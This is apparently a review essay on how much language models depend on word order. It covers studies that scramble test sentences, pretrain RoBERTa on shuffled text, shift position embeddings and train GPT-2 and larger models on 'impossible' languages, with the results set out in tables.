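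Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested what this means for benchmarks. They wrote a program that takes a sentence's words in random order and searches for the order to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability. It cuts the sentence into pieces, rearranges them and keeps any change that raises the probability. They fine-tuned BERT on normal text and gave it three versions of the test sentences.

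| Test | Original order | Random order | Order inferred from the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| RTE (entailment) | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

A system that never sees the original word order can therefore get 79.4% on MNLI, about 95% of BERT's normal score. BERT does use the order it receives, since the middle and last columns would be identical for a bag-of-words model. But most of what the order contributes can be recovered from the words alone.

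The recovered sentences weren't always equivalent to the originals. In one, Marx and Lenin further Mao's thesis instead of the other way round. Three people compared 250 recovered Wikipedia sentences with the originals and judged more than half of those under 20 words to be similar or identical in meaning. The share was much lower for longer sentences.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, looked at redundancy sentence by sentence. They measured how much knowing the scrambled words *t* raises the probability of the original sentence *s*:

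PMI = log₂( q(s | t) / p(s) )

Here p(s) is a language model's probability for the sentence, and q(s | t) comes from a model they trained to put scrambled words back in order. A high value means the words largely determine the order. As a check, they tested the reordering model on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", and it restored 94.8% of them. For sentences like "Sam beats John", where either man could be the winner, it restored 50.6%, about the rate expected by chance.

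They then took questions that RoBERTa had answered correctly, scrambled the sentences and recorded whether its answer stayed the same. Across seven tasks, answers were more stable when PMI was higher, although the interval around the estimated effect (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. Results differed a lot between tasks. On film reviews, RoBERTa nearly always kept its answer, whatever the PMI. On RTE, which is about entailment like MNLI (not one of the seven tasks), consistency was close to random for sentences with low PMI.

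This reply weakens the 2021 argument considerably. If the words fix the likely meaning, giving a scrambled pair its original label is a reasonable guess, and it is little evidence of whether the model knows syntax. But whichever explanation is right, the benchmark is still a poor test of syntax, because a system can nearly pass it without the original word order. Redundancy also doesn't justify ignoring word order where it changes the meaning, as in McCoy and colleagues' sentences about the lawyer and the judge.

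### Repairing sentences in translation

In *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), Pineau and three of her co-authors studied a case in which guessing the likely meaning can do harm. They reordered English sentences in 16 ways and had machine translation systems translate them into seven languages. A system could translate the reordered sentence as written, however odd, which the researchers called faithfulness, or produce a translation of the normal sentence, which they called robustness.

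Engineers usually want robustness, but a language learner may want to see what their mistaken sentence actually means, and a poet may have chosen an unusual word order on purpose. "The man bit the dog" is also a clear sentence, and a system that silently interpreted it as the more common event, a dog biting a man, would be wrong.

Parthasarathi and colleagues scored robustness by comparing the system's translation of the reordered sentence with a correct translation of the original. They scored faithfulness by comparing the same output with a correct translation reordered by the same rule. Robustness was higher than faithfulness on average for all seven languages and all 16 kinds of reordering. The systems repaired sentences more easily when only certain words had moved, such as when nouns swapped places, than after a complete shuffle.

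The faithfulness score probably exaggerates this for random shuffles. If someone shuffles an English sentence and its German translation separately, even a perfect word-for-word translation of the first won't usually match the second. The score makes more sense for rules like swapping the nouns. The researchers also warned that a system could repair a sentence without understanding it, by relying on which words commonly appear together.

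### Scrambled input in 2026

The closest recent repeat of the 2021 test is *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which compares RoBERTa with current large language models on damaged versions of MNLI, ANLI and other tasks. It measures how much of its lead over chance each model keeps. With all nouns deleted, RoBERTa kept 72% of its lead on MNLI but only 24% on ANLI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% on MNLI and 25% on ANLI, and other large models also kept more on MNLI. The gap between the two datasets was even wider when the words were shuffled.

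Like the 2021 measurement, this one tests whether a model still gives the right label. It also rules out the explanation that the original result came only from fine-tuning RoBERTa on MNLI. Large models without that training show the pattern too, so much of it probably comes from MNLI's questions, unless the models' pretraining data included the answers.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) describes a related effect in reasoning models. Researchers shuffled the words of a model's written reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, then asked for the final answer. 62–90% of the answers survived, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. Since the reasoning may already contain the answer, the result shows that models can extract answers from scrambled text, but not that they could solve a scrambled problem.

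Restoring the order of shuffled words is a different skill from giving a shuffled sentence the same label as the original. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), Kang, He and colleagues scrambled 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean for the OrderProbe benchmark. Each expression has only one accepted order. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the best of 12 models restored 31%. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly while getting its order wrong, so their failure to restore the order is compatible with the tolerance for shuffling that Sinha and colleagues found.

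In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured the distances between sentences in each model's internal representations, and then how well those distances agreed between models. The correlation was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer but reduced the correlation more in later layers.

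So these models do represent shuffled sentences differently from the originals. The 2021 measures could easily miss this, because a model can still give both versions the same label. However, changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely affected the agreement between models. This agreement measure mainly captures broad differences between sentences, so it may be too coarse to detect who advised whom.

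Results from masked-word prediction appear to contradict the NLI study. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, hid one word in each sentence and shuffled the other words and the gap together. The accuracy of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, fell from 30.3% to 0.6% in English and from 29.3% to 1.3% in Russian, whose word endings carry much of the grammar. But guessing one exact word from shuffled text is far harder than choosing among three labels, so a model could fail at it and still do well on scrambled MNLI.

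In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged whole phrases in school mathematics problems in Hindi and Malayalam, which both allow fairly free phrase order. They tried to keep the meaning intact, so a competent reader should still get the same answers. With step-by-step prompting and no worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the Hindi problems fell from 84.0% to 73.6%, and that of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.6% to 25.4%. In this test, sensitivity to word order is a fault, whereas Sinha and colleagues had treated it as the least a model should show.

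## Pretraining on shuffled text

The RoBERTa models that gave the same answers when NLI pairs were scrambled had been pretrained on a great deal of normal English. They might have learned grammar from that text and used it to guess the original sentences. In another 2021 study, Sinha and colleagues therefore shuffled the pretraining text. They found that word order matters little for pretraining, and scrambled that finding for the paper's subtitle, "Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little".

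They wanted to know which of two explanations accounts for the success of masked language models. In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick had argued that BERT "rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline", in which older software labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom. If BERT learns something similar, grammar could be the reason for its scores. The other explanation is that pretraining mostly teaches distributional information, in particular which combinations of words turn up in the same sentence. Shuffling a sentence destroys most of its grammar but keeps those combinations, so a large drop in scores would favour the first explanation and a small drop would favour the second.

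### The models

Sinha and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia articles. The examples below show how shuffling changes the sentence "the tired dog slept under the kitchen table".

| Model | Pretraining |
|---|---|
| Natural | The original text |
| Shuffled | Each sentence in one random order, such as "table the slept kitchen the under dog tired" |
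| Chunks of two, three or four | The same, but some neighbouring words move together, such as "dog slept the tired kitchen table under the" |
| Frequency only | Words and names drawn at random, as often as they occur in the original text |
| No positions | The original text, but the model has no position embeddings |
| Untrained | None |

Neighbouring words in the frequency-only text are unrelated, so the model trained on it can learn which words are common but not which ones go together. The model without position embeddings treats its input as an unordered collection of words. All the pretrained models were trained on a tenth of the text and for a fifth of the steps used for the published RoBERTa, so their scores are best compared with each other.

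### Scores after fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on normally ordered sentences. The last column of this table is calculated by dividing the shuffled model's gain over the untrained model by the natural model's gain. On MNLI, for example, the shuffled model gained 16.9 points and the natural model gained 20.4.

| Task | Natural | Shuffled | Frequency only | Untrained | Share of gain |
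|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.5% | 89.1% | 66.9% | 62.2% | 89% |
| PAWS (paraphrases with swapped words) | 94.5% | 89.7% | 58.6% | 56.6% | 87% |
| MRPC (paraphrases from news) | 89.1% | 86.1% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 84% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 71.9% | 65.7% | 83% |
| RTE (entailment) | 73.6% | 68.5% | 53.7% | 53.0% | 75% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% | 82.0% | 72% |

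The shuffled model scored 3.3 points lower than the natural one on average when a seventh task, on duplicate questions, is included. The gap was only 1.3 points when the shuffling kept chunks of four words intact. The frequency-only model did little better than the untrained one on most tasks, so seeing the vocabulary alone doesn't explain the shuffled model's success.

CoLA, the one GLUE task about grammar itself, has a model judge whether sentences are acceptable English. The natural model scored 52 and the shuffled one 31, on a scale where 0 means no relation to human judgements. But the natural model's scores had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs. This made the most relevant task also the noisiest, and the researchers left it out of the average.

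PAWS is the most informative result. Its pairs include sentences like "the train from Lyon to Paris" and "the train from Paris to Lyon", which contain the same words but mean different things. A model that knew only which words occur together would struggle with them. The shuffled model got 89.7%, so it must have been using word order, and the obvious place to have learned it is fine-tuning. (Some of the score may come from a flaw in PAWS, since Yu and Ettinger found in 2021 that the distance between the swapped words is a clue to the answer.)

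To check this, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences and tested the models on normal ones. Accuracy hardly fell on QNLI and on duplicate questions, and models could still exceed 80% on MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC. Accuracy fell most on PAWS, RTE and CoLA. So some tasks need little information about word order, and for others a model can learn much of what it needs during fine-tuning.

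One result doesn't fit a pure co-occurrence account. The model without position embeddings was trained on natural text, with its word co-occurrences intact, yet scored 63.4% on MNLI, slightly below the untrained model. Part of the reason may be that it can't distinguish the premise's words from the hypothesis's. But it also did badly on film reviews, where each input is a single sentence. Somehow position embeddings were very useful even to models trained on shuffled text.

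### Probing for grammar

The researchers next looked for grammar inside the models before fine-tuning. In one type of test, they trained a small network to parse sentences from a model's internal representations. On news text, it attached 87.0% of words to the right place in the parse for the natural model, 85.6% for the model trained on shuffled four-word chunks and 79.4% for the shuffled model.

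These gaps look modest, but the frequency-only model got 80.1% even though its training text had no sentence structure to learn from. The probe must therefore have learned much of its parsing from the nearly 40,000 parsed sentences it was trained on. A good score on such a probe is weak evidence that pretraining taught the model grammar, including in earlier studies that used similar probes on BERT.

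Other probes need no training. The researchers hid the verb in sentences like "The letters from the bank ___ on the table" and checked whether the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is". The singular noun "bank" is closer to the verb, so the model has to identify the subject. The natural model got 91% right and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling the text in four-word chunks only raised this to 67%. On a second set of sentences, built to differ only in grammaticality, the natural model got 88% and the shuffled model 71%. A third set, with random words substituted into real sentences, showed no gap, but the natural model got only 69% on it.

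The shuffled model thus lacked a basic piece of English grammar, but its GLUE scores barely reflected this. Sinha and colleagues suggested two explanations. The benchmarks and probes may be too weak, in which case the field needs tests that can't be passed without grammar. Or researchers may have overstated how much people rely on word order, and understanding may depend more on knowing how the world works, much of which a model can infer from word combinations.

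The agreement results fit the first reading better. The second has some merit, because the words of a sentence often reveal their order, but full shuffling is hard for people too. Francis Mollica and colleagues found in 2020 that the brain's language areas respond to scrambled sentences about as strongly as to normal ones if related words stay close together. When the scrambling moved related words far apart, the response fell to the level for a list of unconnected words.

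### How word order leaked into the shuffled text

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the same models and found that shuffling had not removed all information about order. They gave the models intact sentences and trained a linear classifier to tell from the representations of two words which came first. With 10,000 examples, it was right 80% of the time for the model trained on natural text, 72% for the one trained on shuffled text and 50% for the one without position embeddings.

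A model with position embeddings receives each word's position as part of its input, so this doesn't show that the model trained on shuffled text had learned English word order. But the classifier could still handle two positions that the researchers had left out of its training, so the model must have learned how positions relate to one another, for instance that position 7 lies between 6 and 8. It is odd that a model could learn this from shuffled text, but Ravishankar and colleagues found three ways it could have happened.

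Most importantly, Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed together. When one piece is hidden, the pieces beside it are the best clues, so the model learns to use neighbouring positions. This would also explain why position embeddings were so useful.

Short sentences also keep some of their order when shuffled. Because no word may stay in its original place, "dogs chase cats" has only two permitted shuffles, "chase cats dogs" and "cats dogs chase", and each preserves a pair of neighbours from the original. The last clue is sentence length. Some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences, so a word carries a little information about how far away the end of the sentence is. In small models trained for the purpose, this information was enough to produce some structure in the position embeddings, even when the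 text was shuffled after being split into subwords.

These small models weren't suitable for fine-tuning on benchmarks, so the reply leaves open how much the shuffled model's scores depended on the leak. A different experiment suggests that the leak mattered. Ravishankar and colleagues took the model pretrained without position embeddings and added them just before fine-tuning. Scores didn't improve, except slightly on MNLI, where adding random noise helped too. Fine-tuning apparently has too little data for a model to learn to use positions from scratch. The shuffled model could learn English word order during fine-tuning because it had already learned to use positions in pretraining.

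### Harder tasks

The reply also tested the models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and on WinoGrande, which is based on Winograd schemas. In these sentences, the reader has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the answer depends on who did the explaining, which only the word order shows.

| Task | Natural | Shuffled | Chunks of four | No positions |
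|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 52.7 |
| Winograd schemas | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD (filling gaps about a news story), F1 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 23.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 66.0 |
| Words in Context (word senses) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 55.4 |
| MultiRC (questions on a passage), F1 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 60.8 | 55.6 |

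The score drops by the most points on ReCoRD, but the shuffled model keeps about three quarters of the natural model's lead over the one without positions. The WinoGrande result is stronger evidence against the original claim. The natural model scores 12.9 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the shuffled model only 5.7. On the Winograd schemas, the shuffled model does no better than the one without positions.

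Ravishankar and colleagues describe the losses on MultiRC and COPA as minimal, in line with the GLUE results. This is true of the F1 score for MultiRC, which gives credit for partly correct answers, but the share of questions answered completely correctly fell from 21.9% to 15.0%.

The reply doesn't dispute the original GLUE scores, which still show that a model can do well on GLUE without seeing normal sentences in pretraining. The broader claim, that "purely distributional information largely explains the success of pre-training", now has weaker support. The shuffled text contained more than distributional information, and natural word order in pretraining made a much bigger difference on tasks designed to block shortcuts.

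In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) later tested the same models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA" and found only slight differences between those trained on natural text and those trained on shuffled text. But the frequency-only model was also close to the natural one, although its training text could hardly have taught it which city belongs to which country. The analogies may therefore be solvable without world knowledge, for example from the names themselves.

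### Shifting the position numbers

Since position embeddings had turned out to matter so much, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested what they teach a model. Many models of the time, including RoBERTa, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, had a separate learned vector for each position and added it to the vector for the token there:

input at position *i* = token vector + position vector *i*

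The meaning of a sentence depends on where its words stand relative to each other. "Smoking kills" means the same at the start of a text as after a hundred other words. The researchers therefore added the same number *k* to every position. With *k* = 100, the tokens of a sentence get positions 101, 102, 103 instead of 1, 2, 3. Their order and the distances between them don't change, so the shift should hardly affect a model that had learned relative order.

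The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of sentences. RoBERTa still performed well when positions were shifted, but BART, GPT-2 and OPT became much worse at giving the grammatical version the higher probability. More than 70% of the sentences were most predictable to GPT-2 with no shift. On six other tasks, shifting usually lowered OPT's accuracy, and larger versions, up to 30 billion parameters, were affected more. For some prompts, though, a shifted position gave the best result.

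Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem. Models fine-tuned at one shift did worse when tested at another. They also did worse when fine-tuned and tested at the same nonzero shift, so a mismatch between training and test can't be the whole explanation.

The input is somewhat artificial, because a model like GPT-2 normally sees position 101 only after a hundred other tokens, and here almost nothing came before it. The researchers had to keep the opening marker in its usual place and add an end-of-sentence marker to get reasonable scores. Some of the damage may come from this gap rather than from a poor grasp of relative order. Still, RoBERTa's resilience shows that a model can learn to handle the shift. It also fits Ravishankar and colleagues' finding that similarity between RoBERTa's position embeddings depended mostly on distance.

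Newer models mostly avoid the problem by design. Rotary position embeddings, which *LeRoPE* calls "the standard choice for modern language models" (*LeRoPE*, 2026), turn each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position. As Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows, the angles then partly cancel when the model compares a token at position *m* with one at position *n*:

score = *q*ᵀ R((*n* − *m*)θ) *k*

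Here *q* and *k* are the two tokens' vectors before rotation, R is the rotation and θ sets its speed. Only the difference *n* − *m* remains, and adding 100 to both positions leaves it unchanged, so the 2022 test would have no effect.

Open models released in autumn 2026 use several such methods, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Mistral's trillion-parameter model uses a variant of rotary embeddings in three quarters of its layers and no position encoding in the rest. Meta's uses rotary embeddings only in layers whose attention is limited to nearby text. Others learn to favor certain distances between tokens. None of these methods gives a token a vector for its absolute position, so the 2022 finding doesn't apply to them. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish these details, so those models can't be checked in the same way.

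### Training generative models on "impossible" languages

All the shuffled models from 2021 were masked language models, whereas today's chatbots are based on models that predict the next token. Research on training next-token models on shuffled text grew out of a different dispute, over Noam Chomsky's claim that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered English. They shuffled tokens after splitting the words, which prevents the subword leak. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Randomly shuffled English was the hardest to learn, followed by English shuffled in a fixed way for each sentence length. English shuffled only within groups of three tokens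 was almost as easy to learn as normal English, and so was English with reversed sentences. Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 is biased towards text in which words that predict each other are close together. The main results were the same without position embeddings, since a model that sees only earlier tokens can still learn something about order.

The 2024 study doesn't contradict the 2021 study. Kallini and colleagues measured how well a model predicts shuffled text, while Sinha and colleagues measured how well a model pretrained on shuffled text performs after fine-tuning on normal text. The 2024 study shows that order matters for next-token prediction, but it has no results on tasks like MNLI.

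It is also unclear how much the perplexities reveal about the models. A sentence of ten different tokens has about 3.6 million possible orders, and no person or model can predict which one a random shuffle will produce. The commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection, that the hardest languages are more complex or random, and points out that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Comparisons with reversed or locally shuffled text are therefore more informative, and they show only small differences.

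Studies of other languages disagree about these smaller differences. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 learned 11 of 12 real languages better than all their shuffled versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But GPT-2 learned real Russian, Turkish and Arabic less well than English shuffled in groups of three. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons in nine languages, and GPT-2 learned the real language better in only 28, about what chance would give. They left out random shuffles and included milder changes, such as swapping the first and third tokens. They also used a different tokenizer and different training settings, which they acknowledge could have changed the outcome.

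Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, treat both kinds of result as evidence about what makes a language easy for a model to learn. This seems more productive than a yes-or-no verdict on Chomsky's claim, because the answer depends so much on how researchers alter the language.

The newest study, *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks at larger models, training GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on altered English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on a matching unaltered version.

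| Change to the text | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +92% | +39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Reversed from a random point onwards | +10% | +7% | +3% |
| Verb marker placed four words late | +33% | +13% | +1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But Llama and Qwen had already been trained on trillions of tokens of mostly normal text, and the researchers only fine-tuned them on the altered versions. A model that already handles English well may need to learn only the rule that rearranges it. The random shuffle has no rule to learn, and with it the gap didn't shrink as model size increased in either family. In Qwen it grew from 34% in the smallest version to 39% in the largest. One would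 expect this if larger models make better use of normal word order and so lose more without it.
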